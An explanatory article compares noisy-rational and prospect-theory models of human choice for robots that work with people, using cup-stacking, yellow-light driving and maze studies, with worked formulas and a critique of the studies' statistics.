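# Structured models of human error versus noisy rationality in human-robot user studies

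## What does it mean to treat a partner's mistakes as noise?

Robots that share a task with people need a model of human choice, a rule that gives a probability to each thing the person might do next. For example, a robot arm and a person might work across a table from each other, stacking five cups into a tower. More than one tower is possible, and the person does not announce a plan. If both reach for the same cup, the arm has to stop, back away and compute a new path while the person waits. The arm could avoid the clash by holding still until the person has chosen, but this would waste the time that a helper should save. It therefore needs to predict which cup the person will choose before their hand gets there.

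Roboticists usually predict human behaviour with the noisy-rational model, or Boltzmann model, in which people choose the best option most of the time and otherwise err at random. Structured models attribute errors to causes such as a dislike of risk or a short memory, and so predict the direction in which a person will err. Psychologists have documented many errors of this sort, but evidence that a robot gains by modelling them has to come from user studies, in which people work with robots or software partners built on one model or the other.

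### The noisy-rational model

The model needs a list of the person's possible actions and a reward R for each. Where an action can turn out in several ways, R is the expected reward: the reward of each outcome times its probability, added up. The probability that the person takes action a is then

P(a) = exp(θR(a)) / Σ exp(θR(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. In short, P(a) is proportional to exp(θR(a)). The number θ, the rationality coefficient, sets how closely choice follows reward. It runs from zero, where every action is equally likely, towards infinity, where the person always takes the best one. Some authors write β or α for the same quantity.

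The cups can supply the numbers. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, offered people 20 points for a stable tower that never fell and 105 points for an unstable one that collapsed 80 per cent of the time. A collapse earned nothing, so the unstable tower was worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average, one point more than the stable tower. With two options the formula depends only on that difference, and it gives these probabilities:

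| θ | Unstable tower (expected 21 points) | Stable tower (20 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

If the prize for the unstable tower rises to 150 points, that tower is worth 30 points on average, and at θ = 0.5 the probability of choosing the stable tower drops from 37.8 per cent to 0.7 per cent. Under this model, a person with a fixed θ often makes mistakes that lose few points on average but rarely makes ones that lose many. The value of θ also depends on the units of reward (counting in tenths of a point makes θ ten times smaller), so its size in one task means little in another.

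In the table, the probability of choosing the worse option never rises above 50 per cent, and the dispute between the two kinds of model starts with this limit. If Δ is the difference in expected reward between two options, the probability of the worse option divided by that of the better one is exp(−θΔ). Since neither θ nor Δ can be negative, this ratio cannot exceed one, so the worse of two options can never get more than half the probability. With more than two options, the best one is still the most likely, or tied for most likely. Kwon and colleagues write that the closest the model can get to a suboptimal person is a uniform distribution over all actions. In a plainer account of the same work, the Stanford AI Lab adds that no tuning of θ helps.

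Suppose that eight in ten people build the stable tower. The best-fitting non-negative θ is then zero, so the robot plans as if both towers were equally likely, even though most of the group shares a strong preference. Any θ above zero makes the robot do worse, because it prepares for the tower that most people will not build. A negative θ would predict the stable tower more than half the time, but only by describing people who prefer lower rewards, and prefer them more strongly the more they give up.

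The formula goes back to a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, in which the probability of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) shows that this rule becomes the noisy-rational model when desirability grows exponentially with reward. The same exponential form also comes from work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's rewards from their behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) derives it by finding the distribution over routes that matches observed driving and assumes nothing further.

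The formula has different names in different fields. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the multinomial logit model and, for choices between pairs, the Bradley–Terry model, while game theorists speak of quantal response. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a derivation in which people must spend energy to find out which option is best, so the "noise" need not mean carelessness. On that reading, the formula is already a simple theory of bounded rationality, meaning choice under limits of time, computation, memory or information, but it does not specify which mistakes those limits produce.

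The noisy-rational model can also predict badly when nobody has made a mistake. Luce's rule treats every option as separate, so near-copies of an option draw probability away from the rest. Bobu and colleagues tested this with 80 online participants, who chose among paths around an obstacle. When one good path led left and one led right, 47.5 per cent of people went left. A second group saw the same left path beside three similar right-hand ones, all equally short. The noisy-rational model predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, but 41 per cent did. A version of the model that corrects for similarity predicted 47.5 per cent, which the data did not rule out. A poor score for the noisy-rational model is therefore not by itself evidence of human bias, because it can result from how the researchers listed the options.

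### Random error and systematic deviation

The noisy-rational model treats errors as random. It draws each choice independently, so one error doesn't help predict the next, and over many choices the errors scatter around the best option. A systematic deviation recurs in the same direction, whether in one person over time or across many people who face the same choice, as with the eight in ten above.

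*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the difference with a commuter who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, yet the commuter takes route A four days running. Any human observer would expect route A on the fifth day. But if the robot already knows that the goal is to reach the office quickly, the noisy-rational model still predicts route B, with the same confidence as on the first day, because past actions do not alter its prediction once the current situation is given.

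Outside robotics, developers of language models often make the same assumption when they train on people's choices between pairs of answers, fitting those choices with the noisy-rational formula and a fixed coefficient. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a fixed coefficient treats every departure from reward as uniform random noise, when human judges have biases that lean one way. Their remedy is to lower the coefficient for judgements that look biased, which gives those judgements less weight in training. This would not help a robot anticipate a biased choice, because a lower coefficient only moves the prediction closer to 50 per cent.

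All this holds when the rewards are known. If the robot has to infer them, the noisy-rational model can explain a repeated mistake as something the person prefers. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that leaves out temptation infers that the person values smoking, and it may still predict their smoking very well. In a simulated example, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The paper's own model, which allows for people giving in to nearby temptations, assigns a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café.

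More data will not always settle such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable account of how the person turns reward into action. For example, a person who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative. Preferring simple explanations does not remove the ambiguity, so researchers have to add an assumption that does not come from the data.

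Most user studies assume that participants value only points. The researchers announce what each outcome is worth and count a choice as suboptimal if it earns fewer points on average. But participants may also care about other things, such as not watching a tower fall. With θ = 1, a noisy-rational model that assigns the stable tower a value of about 22.4 points instead of 20 predicts that participants will choose it eight times in ten. Researchers need several sets of payoffs to distinguish this explanation from a theory of risk, because a fixed bonus of 2.4 points and a distorted view of probabilities lead to different predictions only when the prizes and odds change.

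The structured models differ in the cause that they name:

- Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, holds that people respond to distorted versions of both rewards and probabilities, so that a sure 20 points can outweigh a one-in-five chance of 105.
- A myopic model describes a person who makes the best next move and ignores what follows, for instance by taking the nearest cup although the tower needs it last.
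- Models of limited perception describe people who choose sensibly given what they have noticed, but who have not noticed everything.
- In models of limited memory, people act on information that they have partly lost or that has gone out of date.
- Models of limited reasoning depth cap the number of steps that a person thinks ahead, or the number of rounds of "she expects that I expect".

Several of these fit resource rationality, the broader idea that people maximise expected utility given the time and effort that computation takes and the limits of the mind. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) recommends this idea to engineers.

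Few structured models eliminate noise. The risk-aware model of Kwon and colleagues transforms rewards and probabilities using prospect theory, then puts them into the same exponential formula, with the same θ. The comparison is therefore between noise alone and noise around a shifted target, and the second model has extra parameters that can improve its fit even if the theory behind them is wrong.

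### How user studies compare the models

Researchers judge the models by how well they predict people's choices, how well the human-robot team performs, and what people say about the robot. A model can do well on one of these measures and fail on another.

To measure predictive accuracy, many studies report the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution of choices lies from the observed one. It is calculated by multiplying each option's observed share by the logarithm of observed share over predicted share, then adding the results. If 80 per cent of people build the stable tower and the model predicts 50 per cent, the divergence is 0.193; a perfect prediction scores zero. Some studies report the logarithm of the divergence, which can make small differences between accurate predictions look large. In the same example, predictions of 75 and 79 per cent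 have log divergences of about −5.0 and −8.1, although they are practically the same for a robot deciding which cup to take.

The other common measure is log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each choice people made, summed or averaged. Values nearer zero are better. The two measures agree closely. If eight of ten people build the stable tower, the coin-toss prediction has a log-likelihood of −6.93 and the perfect prediction has one of −5.00, so the difference per person is again 0.193.

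A good score means much less if the researchers computed it on the same choices they used to fit the model. A model with more parameters can fit chance patterns in a small sample, and Kwon and colleagues warn that theirs could overfit when data are scarce. Researchers can check for this by scoring the model on held-out choices, which they did not use to fit it. In an early example, Ziebart and colleagues collected more than 100,000 miles of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, fitted their model to a fifth of the usable trips, and scored it on the remaining 7,403. The model's most likely route matched at least 90 per cent of the driver's actual distance on 53 per cent of those trips, against 43 per cent for a rule that picked the fastest route. The test can also be made harder by holding out whole people or whole tasks, since a robot will meet new people and new tasks.

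Team performance covers the time to finish, the score, and interference, such as the number of times the robot and person go for the same object. Kwon and colleagues recorded how far the robot's gripper travelled, since an arm that has to change its plan moves further. Better prediction does not guarantee better performance. If the arm only decides which of two cups to leave for the person, and both possible clashes are equally bad, its action changes only when the predicted probability that the person will take a given cup crosses 50 per cent. Raising that probability from 60 to 90 per cent therefore has no effect on the robot's action, while raising it from 45 to 55 does. The noisy-rational model cannot make that second change when the cup is the worse option, because it never gives the worse of two options a probability above 50 per cent.

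User ratings usually come from Likert items, statements such as "the robot understood me" with which people agree or disagree on five or seven points. Strictly, a Likert scale is a set of related items whose scores add up to one measure, because the answer to a single item contains a lot of error. In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) recommend at least four items per scale. They checked 110 papers from four years of the main human-robot interaction conference and found only three that had both designed such scales correctly and tested them with suitable statistics, so small differences in ratings are somewhat suspect. Many studies add a forced preference, asking people which of two robots they would rather work with. This detects a slight preference that a seven-point item may miss, but doesn't show how slight it is. Ratings and behaviour can also disagree, so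 Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, advise researchers to collect both.

A forced preference requires each person to have met both robots. This is a within-subjects (or "within-participants") design; in a between-subjects design, each person meets only one. Each person serves as their own control, so a participant's slowness or general distrust of machines affects both robots' results and cancels out in the comparison. The study therefore needs fewer people, which matters when every session occupies a laboratory and a robot arm. However, people get faster with practice and grow tired, and the second robot may get the credit or the blame. Hoffman and Zhao recommend counterbalancing, in which half the participants start with each robot, along with a practice run before the measured trials and a statistical check for remaining order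 effects.

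## How does a prospect-theory model predict a partner's choice?

The risk-aware model of Kwon and colleagues uses cumulative prospect theory (CPT) to distort the rewards and probabilities in the noisy-rational formula. Five parameters, in addition to θ, control the distortions.

The formulas and the usual parameter values come from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). They asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money, to find the sure amount that each student valued as much as each gamble. They estimated the parameters for each student and reported the medians, which this section uses unless it states other values.

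### Perceived rewards

The model replaces each reward R with a perceived value v(R):

v(R) = R^α for gains (R ≥ 0)

v(R) = −λ(−R)^β for losses (R < 0)

The exponent α (median 0.88) lies between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, a person cares less about each extra point as the prize grows. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of $1 against $10,001 and $1 million against $1.01 million. The gap is $10,000 both times, but at α = 0.88 the first gap counts for about twice as much as the second. Since a gamble usually has a larger top prize than the sure option, a low α makes people more likely to choose the sure gain. The exponent β (also 0.88) does the same to losses. A very large loss feels less than proportionally bad, so the person would rather risk it than accept a smaller loss for certain. Neither α nor β is the rationality coefficient here.

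The multiplier λ (median 2.25) sets how much more heavily a person weighs a loss than an equal gain. A person with λ above 1 turns down fair bets. In Tversky and Kahneman's study, the median student accepted a coin-flip bet that could lose $100 only if it could also win $202. Students also wanted more compensation for a worse outcome when it counted as a loss. They compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with a bet whose possible loss was $30 larger, and wanted a prize $62 larger in return. When the researchers added $70 to every outcome, so that nobody could lose anything, a $29 increase was enough.

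### Perceived probabilities

For gains, the model converts a probability p into a weight:

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The weight for losses, w⁻(p), has the same form with δ in place of γ. If γ is 1, the weight equals the true probability. As γ falls, the person reacts more to the step from impossible to barely possible, and to the step from nearly certain to certain, and less to changes in between. With the medians, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69, the weights are:

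| True probability | Weight if it is a gain | Weight if it is a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| 80% | 60.7% | 66.9% |
| 95% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 94.5% |

People give too much weight to chances below about one in three and too little to larger ones. A risk-aware model therefore describes people who take risks in some situations and avoid them in others. The students favoured the gamble in 78 per cent of choices about unlikely gains (a chance of 10 per cent or less) and the sure amount in 88 per cent of choices about likely gains (50 per cent or more). The pattern reversed for losses. Students avoided the gamble in 80 per cent of choices when the loss was unlikely and took it in 87 per cent when the loss was likely. All four tendencies appeared in 22 of the 25 students.

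Tversky and Kahneman claim a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent. The formula also violates the theory when γ is very small, because the weight no longer always rises with the probability. At γ = 0.2, a 1 per cent chance gets a weight of 7.5 per cent and an even chance gets only 5.4 per cent. Kwon and colleagues allow γ and δ to take any value from 0 to 1, which includes these small values of γ.

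### Why the weights are cumulative

The model needs one more step when an action has several possible outcomes. Suppose the unstable tower earned 105 points with a probability of 10 per cent and 104 points with another 10 per cent, instead of 105 points with a probability of 20 per cent. This version is slightly worse, but if the model converted each probability separately, it would give each 10 per cent chance a weight of 18.6 per cent. The total weight would be 37.3 per cent, compared with 26.1 per cent for the original 20 per cent chance. The worse version would therefore have a higher perceived value, 22.3 compared with 15.7.

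CPT avoids this by converting running totals of probability. It ranks the gains from best to worst. The best gain, with probability p₁, gets the weight w⁺(p₁). The second gets the amount it adds to the converted total, w⁺(p₁ + p₂) − w⁺(p₁). In the example, the 104-point prize adds only about 7 per cent, so the altered tower is valued just below the original, as it should be. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst and using w⁻.

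With this method, the best and worst outcomes tend to get the most extra weight. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the calculation with a die roll in which an even number wins that many dollars and an odd number loses that many. Each outcome has a true probability of 16.7 per cent. With their median parameters, winning $6 gets a weight of 23.9 per cent and losing $5 gets 23.1 per cent, while the other four outcomes get between 8 and 12 per cent each.

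The six weights add up to about 87 per cent, because gains and losses go through separate functions. Tversky and Kahneman leave the total as it is, but Kwon and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to 100 per cent. Rescaling makes a difference only for actions that mix gains with losses. With the rescaled weights, the die game has a perceived value of about −1.6, even though it pays 50 cents on average, mainly because λ more than doubles the losses. At θ = 1, the model predicts that a person would agree to play 16 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent under the noisy-rational model.

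### From perceived values to a prediction

The model multiplies each perceived reward by its weight and adds up the results to get the perceived value V(a) of an action. This value replaces the expected reward in the noisy-rational formula, so P(a) is proportional to exp(θV(a)). When V and expected reward rank two options differently, the model predicts that most people will choose the one that has the lower expected reward.

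The noise is an addition to the 1992 theory, in which a person always takes the option with the higher value. The published medians therefore don't include a θ, and the robot's designers have to estimate one. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, Stott (2006) points out that the value function, the weighting function and the noise rule make predictions only in combination. Stott fitted 256 combinations to experimental data and found that the parts interact, so a value of α estimated with one noise rule may not suit a robot that uses another.

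The noisy-rational model is the special case of the risk-aware model in which all five parameters equal 1. With α, β and λ at 1, v(R) is R. With γ and δ at 1, the denominator of the weighting formula is p + (1 − p) = 1, so the weight is p. Each outcome's weight, computed from the running totals, is then its own probability. These weights already add up to 100 per cent, so V is the expected reward. The risk-aware model can therefore reproduce any prediction the noisy-rational model makes, at any θ.

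The best-fitting risk-aware model therefore always scores at least as well as the best-fitting noisy-rational model on the choices used to fit them both. This isn't guaranteed for held-out choices, or for every set of parameters that a robot might use. For their driving study, Kwon and colleagues drew 30 sets of parameters with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which moves at random through the possible values and visits those that explain the data well more often. Any of these sets may fit the data less well than the best set.

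### A driver at a yellow light

Kwon and colleagues asked people to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. If the light has a 5 per cent chance of turning red and a driver who makes it through pays nothing, accelerating costs $25 on average. The noisy-rational model therefore predicts that most drivers will accelerate whenever the late fine is more than $25.

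In the CPT model, the 5 per cent chance of a ticket gets a weight of about 11 per cent. This makes accelerating as unattractive as a certain loss of about $41, so the model predicts that most drivers will stop for any late fine up to that amount. Between $25 and $41, the two models disagree about which action is more likely. The weighting alone would raise the limit to $56, but β lowers it to $41 because a $500 ticket feels less than twenty times as bad as a $25 one. Loss aversion does not affect the limit because every outcome is a loss or zero, so λ multiplies the value of both options equally. It only makes the choice more decisive, exactly as a larger θ would, so a robot could not tell the two parameters apart from choices of this kind alone.

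The students' answers agree with this calculation, as expected, because the parameters come from the same data. The median student found a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for certain, and the formula gives $8.26. When the chance of losing $100 was 95 per cent, the median answer was $84, well below the average loss of $95. With the same parameters, prospect theory predicts that a driver who is almost sure to meet a red light will be more inclined to take the risk than the noisy-rational model predicts.

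### Two towers

The cup-stacking task offers 20 sure points for the stable tower and a 20 per cent chance of 105 points for the unstable one. Nobody can lose points, so β, λ and δ do not affect the perceived values, which depend only on α and γ. The sure points are worth 20^0.88 = 14.0. The prize of 105 points is worth 60.1, and its 20 per cent chance has a weight of 26.1 per cent, so the unstable tower is worth 0.261 × 60.1 = 15.7. With the standard parameters, the unstable tower therefore has the higher value under CPT, as it does under expected reward.

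This may be surprising in a model known for predicting caution. Switching on one distortion at a time shows where the result comes from:

| Distortion | α | γ | Stable tower | Unstable tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Rewards only | 0.88 | 1 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| Probabilities only | 1 | 0.61 | 20.0 | 27.4 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.61 | 14.0 | 15.7 |

The curved value function reduces the perceived value of the large prize and would by itself make the person favour the stable tower. But people overweight small probabilities such as 20 per cent, and here this effect is stronger. With both distortions, the person values the gamble as much as 22.8 guaranteed points. At θ = 1, the model gives the unstable tower an 85 per cent probability of being chosen, compared with 73 per cent under the noisy-rational model. The two values of θ are not strictly comparable, because one applies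 to points and the other to perceived values.

The model needs different parameter values to predict the stable tower, which most participants chose. With γ at 0.61, α must be below about 0.81. The choice the model predicts in this task therefore depends on its parameter values, not on prospect theory alone.

### What the robot has to know

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot needs to know the rewards and probabilities of the person's options. They suggest that it can often learn them from experience, for example by counting how often the unstable tower falls.

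A CPT model also needs a reference point, the reward that counts as neither a gain nor a loss. Adding 50 points to every outcome does not change the noisy-rational model's predictions, which depend only on the differences between rewards, but it can turn losses into gains and so change a CPT prediction. Kwon and colleagues set the reference point at zero points. A builder might instead regard the stable tower's 20 sure points as already earned. The unstable tower then offers a 20 per cent chance of gaining 85 points and an 80 per cent chance of losing 20. With the same median parameters and the rescaled weights, its value is −8.6, against zero for the stable tower, so the model strongly predicts the stable one. Tversky and Kahneman write that no formal theory of this framing step is available, so the designer has to choose the reference point.

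The true probabilities may also be a poor guide to a person's choices if the person learned them by trial and error. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, note that many studies of people who learn the odds by sampling report the reverse distortion, in which people give small chances too little weight. Modeling this would require γ above 1, but the risk-aware model only allows values up to 1.

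The parameters are the least certain inputs. Imai and colleagues combined 812 estimates from 166 papers. Their average curvature for gains corresponds to α = 0.67, much lower than the 1992 median. Their average sensitivity to probability is 0.68, which corresponds only approximately to γ because it pools gains with losses and combines several weighting formulas. With these averages, the formulas above give the stable tower a value of 7.4 and the unstable one 5.8, which reverses the prediction. For loss aversion, Brown, Imai and colleagues found a mean λ of 1.955 across 607 estimates, somewhat below 2.25.

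The estimates behind these averages also vary widely. The study features that Imai and colleagues recorded, such as the type of reward and the participants' background, explained about half of the differences in curvature and only a fifth of those in sensitivity to probability. The measurement method mattered most. Studies that used lists of sure amounts, much as Tversky and Kahneman did, found less curvature than studies that asked people to choose between two options, as a person choosing a tower does. Imai and colleagues warn against treating these associations as causal, but they are a good reason to estimate the parameters from people doing the robot's own task, as Kwon and colleagues did, rather than use textbook values.

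### Choices that lead to other choices

So far each choice has ended with a reward, but in a longer task an action leads to a new situation in which the person has to choose again. Kwon and colleagues therefore give each situation, or state, a value equal to the total reward a person could expect from there on by always taking the best action. Computing these values requires working backwards, since each depends on the immediate reward of the best action and the values of the states that may follow. Each action then becomes a gamble whose outcomes are the possible next states, with their values in place of rewards, and the CPT formulas apply as before. The probabilities represent the person's uncertainty about the current state and what the robot will do. In the simplest version, the person expects every robot action to be equally likely.

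The researchers tried the method on maze games in which players had a 95 per cent chance of being in one grid and a 5 per cent chance of being in another with the same walls but different rewards. In one maze, a safe road gave 2 points in both grids, while a risky road gave 25 points in the unlikely grid and nothing in the likely one. The risky road is worth 1.25 points on average, so the noisy-rational model predicts that players will take the safe one. With the 1992 medians, CPT values the risky road at 2.2 and the safe road at 1.8, so it predicts that they will take the risky one.

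The distortions apply only to the step the person is about to take. The state values come from undistorted rewards and probabilities, so the model describes someone who misjudges the present risk but expects to judge all later risks correctly.

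## What did the first robot studies with a prospect-theory model find?

Kwon and colleagues compared the risk-aware model with the noisy-rational model in four user studies. In three of them, participants answered a survey or played a computer game, and the researchers measured only how closely each model predicted their choices. In the other study, participants stacked cups with a robot arm that planned with one model or the other. Only this study can show whether better prediction makes the robot a better partner.

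| Study | Participants | Choice | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving survey | 30 online | Stop or accelerate at a yellow light | Log KL divergence |
| Tower survey | 50, mostly online workers | Stable or unstable tower | Log KL divergence |
| Cup stacking with the arm | 10 in a laboratory | Stable or unstable tower | Log KL divergence, completion time, length of the arm's path, ratings |
| Maze games | 17 | Safe or risky roads | Log-likelihood on a second maze |

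### Drivers at a yellow light

The driving survey used the rental-car scenario, in which the driver must choose between a possible $500 ticket and a certain late fine. An autonomous car on the other side of the junction is waiting to turn left across the driver's path, and can go only if the driver is about to stop. Participants only read the scenario, saw a picture of the junction and said whether they would stop or accelerate.

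All 30 participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each answered every version of the question. The light turned red 95 per cent of the time in some versions, which made stopping cheaper on average, and 5 per cent of the time in others, which made accelerating cheaper. Participants had eight seconds to answer half of the questions and no time limit for the rest.

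The researchers also varied how much participants knew about the odds, since real drivers seldom know them exactly. In the vaguest version, participants read only that there was "some probability" of a red light. In another, they read what had happened to earlier cars (in the low-risk case, 19 of the 380 that accelerated had met a red light). The most explicit version gave the percentage. Participants always answered the timed questions before the untimed ones, and the vague versions before the informative ones, so practice could also explain any effect of time or information.

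In a set of control questions, one option had a much lower cost than the other, and participants chose it 93 per cent of the time. They evidently understood the task and wanted to keep their costs down. In the main questions the two options had similar expected costs, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that this similarity is the most important factor in whether people choose suboptimally. The noisy-rational model can account for suboptimal choices between options with similar costs, but not when most people make the same low-cost mistake.

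Most participants stopped in every version, including the low-risk ones, where the light hardly ever turned red. In a 2021 workshop version of the article, Kwon and colleagues give the shares for eight combinations of risk, time and information, and between 55 and 80 per cent of participants stopped in each. Some of these majorities are slim, since 55 per cent of a group of 30 is only one or two people more than half.

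The researchers fitted both models to these choices and scored them by log KL divergence, where lower is better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisy-rational model −3.3. At a stopping rate of 66 per cent, the average of the eight shares, those scores correspond to prediction errors of about 4 and 13 percentage points.

The risk-aware model did much better in the low-risk versions, where the light rarely turned red (t(119) = −17.3, p < .001), but the two models did equally well where it usually turned red (t(119) = 0.42, p = .67). The gap averaged 2.4 across the low-risk and high-risk halves, so it must have been close to 4.8 in the low-risk half.

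The fitted distortions also differed between the low-risk and high-risk versions. In the low-risk versions, the risk-aware model described drivers who overestimated both the chance of a red light and the penalty for running it. In the high-risk versions, it included almost no distortion. Kwon and colleagues therefore describe the drivers as risk-averse when red lights were rare and risk-neutral when they were common. Tversky and Kahneman would also expect people to overweight a 5 per cent chance, but the students they studied were usually risk-seeking when losses were likely, gambling to avoid them.

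The drivers in the survey were too cautious, which is the opposite of the error the article uses to motivate the model. In the article's opening example, a human driver speeds up to beat the light, and a noisy-rational car turns into their path because it predicted they would stop. A car that predicted the surveyed drivers would accelerate would have waited at the junction for people who were stopping anyway, wasting time but endangering nobody.

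Kwon and colleagues simulated the dangerous case. They kept the chance of a red light at 95 per cent, so that stopping was the better choice, and created groups of simulated drivers that ranged from mostly accelerating to mostly stopping. Both models matched the groups that mostly stopped, but only the risk-aware model could match those that mostly accelerated.

With the 1992 parameters, the model treats a 95 per cent chance of a $500 ticket as equivalent to a certain loss of about $416, although the ticket costs $475 on average. If the fine for being late lies between those two amounts, the model predicts that most drivers will accelerate, even though stopping is cheaper. Lower values of β, the exponent for losses, widen this range. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model's advantage depends on people choosing suboptimally, whether they take too much risk or too little. But they invented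 the aggressive drivers, so the simulation shows only that the model could describe such people if a robot met them.

### Choosing a tower

In the tower survey, 50 people, 14 from Stanford and 36 from Mechanical Turk, chose which tower they would build with the robot. The survey listed the rewards (20 and 105 points), but participants had to judge the risk from videos of other people stacking cups with the arm. The stable tower stayed up in all five of its videos, and the unstable tower stayed up in one of five.

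The unstable tower is the better choice only if its chance of standing exceeds 19 per cent (20 divided by 105). A participant who judged from the videos that the chance was slightly below one in five would have had good reason to choose the stable tower, even without the distortions that prospect theory describes.

Eighty-four per cent chose the stable tower. The noisy-rational model had a log KL divergence of −1.3, about what a coin toss would score. This score varied by only ±0.01 across the sampled values of the model's parameter, which is consistent with the model having reached the limit of what it can represent. The risk-aware model scored −8.7, so its predictions were typically within one percentage point of the true share.

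This near-perfect score should be read with caution, because the researchers fitted the model to the same choices they scored it on. With the textbook parameters, the model favours the unstable tower, so it could predict the stable one only because of this fitting. The significance test (t(29) = −13.1, p < .001) is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its 29 degrees of freedom come from 30 sampled sets of parameters, not from the 50 participants.

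### Stacking cups with the arm

Ten members of the Stanford community, aged 20 to 36, took part in the laboratory study. Six had worked before with the robot, a Fetch arm with seven joints. The robot had the positions of the five cups and could pick up and place each one, but it had no advance information about which cups its partner would take. The researchers encouraged participants to earn as many points as possible.

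Each participant first had ten practice trials in random order, half with the arm planning on the noisy-rational model and half on the risk-aware one. By building the towers, they learned how often each one fell. Someone who tried the unstable tower five times had about a one-in-three chance of never seeing it stand, and could then reasonably have thought it a worse bet than it was. In the recorded trials that followed, participants built one tower with each version of the robot, in counterbalanced order.

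According to the Stanford AI Lab, the noisy-rational robot went directly for the closer cup, which was the efficient way to start the unstable tower. But participants built the stable tower in 15 of the 20 recorded trials (75 per cent). The person and the arm often reached for the same cup, and the arm then had to undo its move and plan a new one. The risk-aware robot started with a cup for the stable tower, so it usually stayed out of the person's way.

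Since the rewards and odds never changed, the two models differed in practice only in the robot's opening move. The risk-aware robot's opening was better here because most participants wanted the stable tower, but it would have been wrong for those who did not.

Teams finished their towers sooner with the risk-aware robot (t(9) = 2.89), and the robot's gripper travelled a shorter distance (t(9) = 2.24). Kwon and colleagues treat the distance as an indicator of safety. This evidence is indirect, since a long path means the arm changed its plan, but not necessarily that it came close to anyone's hand.

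Dividing each t-value by the square root of the number of participants gives an effect size, which is the average difference measured in standard deviations of the participants' individual differences. It is 0.91 for time and 0.71 for distance, both sizeable. Neither estimate is precise, because there were only ten participants. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the time saved runs from about a fifth of the observed saving to nearly 1.8 times that saving.

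The result for distance is also weaker than the article suggests. Kwon and colleagues report it as significant at p < .05, but a t-value of 2.24 with nine degrees of freedom gives a two-sided p of about .052. They appear to have used two-sided values elsewhere, since their figure for user preference (t(9) = 2.09, p < .07) is correct only for a two-sided test. The time saving is significant on a two-sided test, with a p of about .02.

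After working with both robots, participants rated them on seven-point scales. The results were mixed:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How efficient was the robot? | Higher for the risk-aware robot (t(9) = 3.01, p < .05) |
| Which robot would you rather work with? | Marginally favoured the risk-aware robot (t(9) = 2.09, p < .07) |
| How enjoyable was the interaction? | No significant difference |
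| How well did the robot understand human behaviour? | No significant difference |
| How well did it predict which cups you would stack? | No significant difference |
| Which robot better anticipated your behaviour? | No significant difference |

The answers leaned towards the risk-aware robot on every question. Each scale was internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely answers to related items agree) above 0.9. Kwon and colleagues had predicted that users would see the risk-aware robot as a better partner that accurately anticipated their decisions. But they claim only partial support for this hypothesis, because some differences, including those on the questions about understanding and anticipation, were not significant. In its summary of the study, the Stanford AI Lab says without qualification that participants preferred the risk-aware robot.

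In written comments, one participant complained that the noisy-rational robot "tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab", and another that it took the same action as they did, which slowed the work down. Participants could see the clash and the delay, which may be why the efficiency rating changed most. But with only ten participants, the study could easily have missed moderate differences on the other scales.

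### Two mazes

Kwon and colleagues report the maze study in an appendix. It is the only one of the four studies with a held-out test. It had 17 participants with a median age of 23. Each played two games on a board of 17 by 15 squares, moving from a start square to either of two goals. They could see the walls and the possible rewards on every square, but did not know which of two sets of rewards applied. One set had a 95 per cent chance of applying and the other 5 per cent.

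Players had two minutes per game and only just enough moves to reach a goal. They could in principle have calculated the best route, but the researchers chose the time limit to make this very difficult, so that players would rely on rough estimates. The researchers also placed large rewards and penalties in the unlikely set, to see when people would chase a small chance of a big win and when they would avoid a small chance of a big loss.

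The researchers fitted both models to each player's choices in one maze, then used them to predict the same player's route through the other. The risk-aware model gave the observed routes a higher likelihood overall (paired t-test, p < .05). This is stronger evidence than the survey scores, because chance patterns in the first maze would not recur in the second and because the test compares players rather than sampled parameters.

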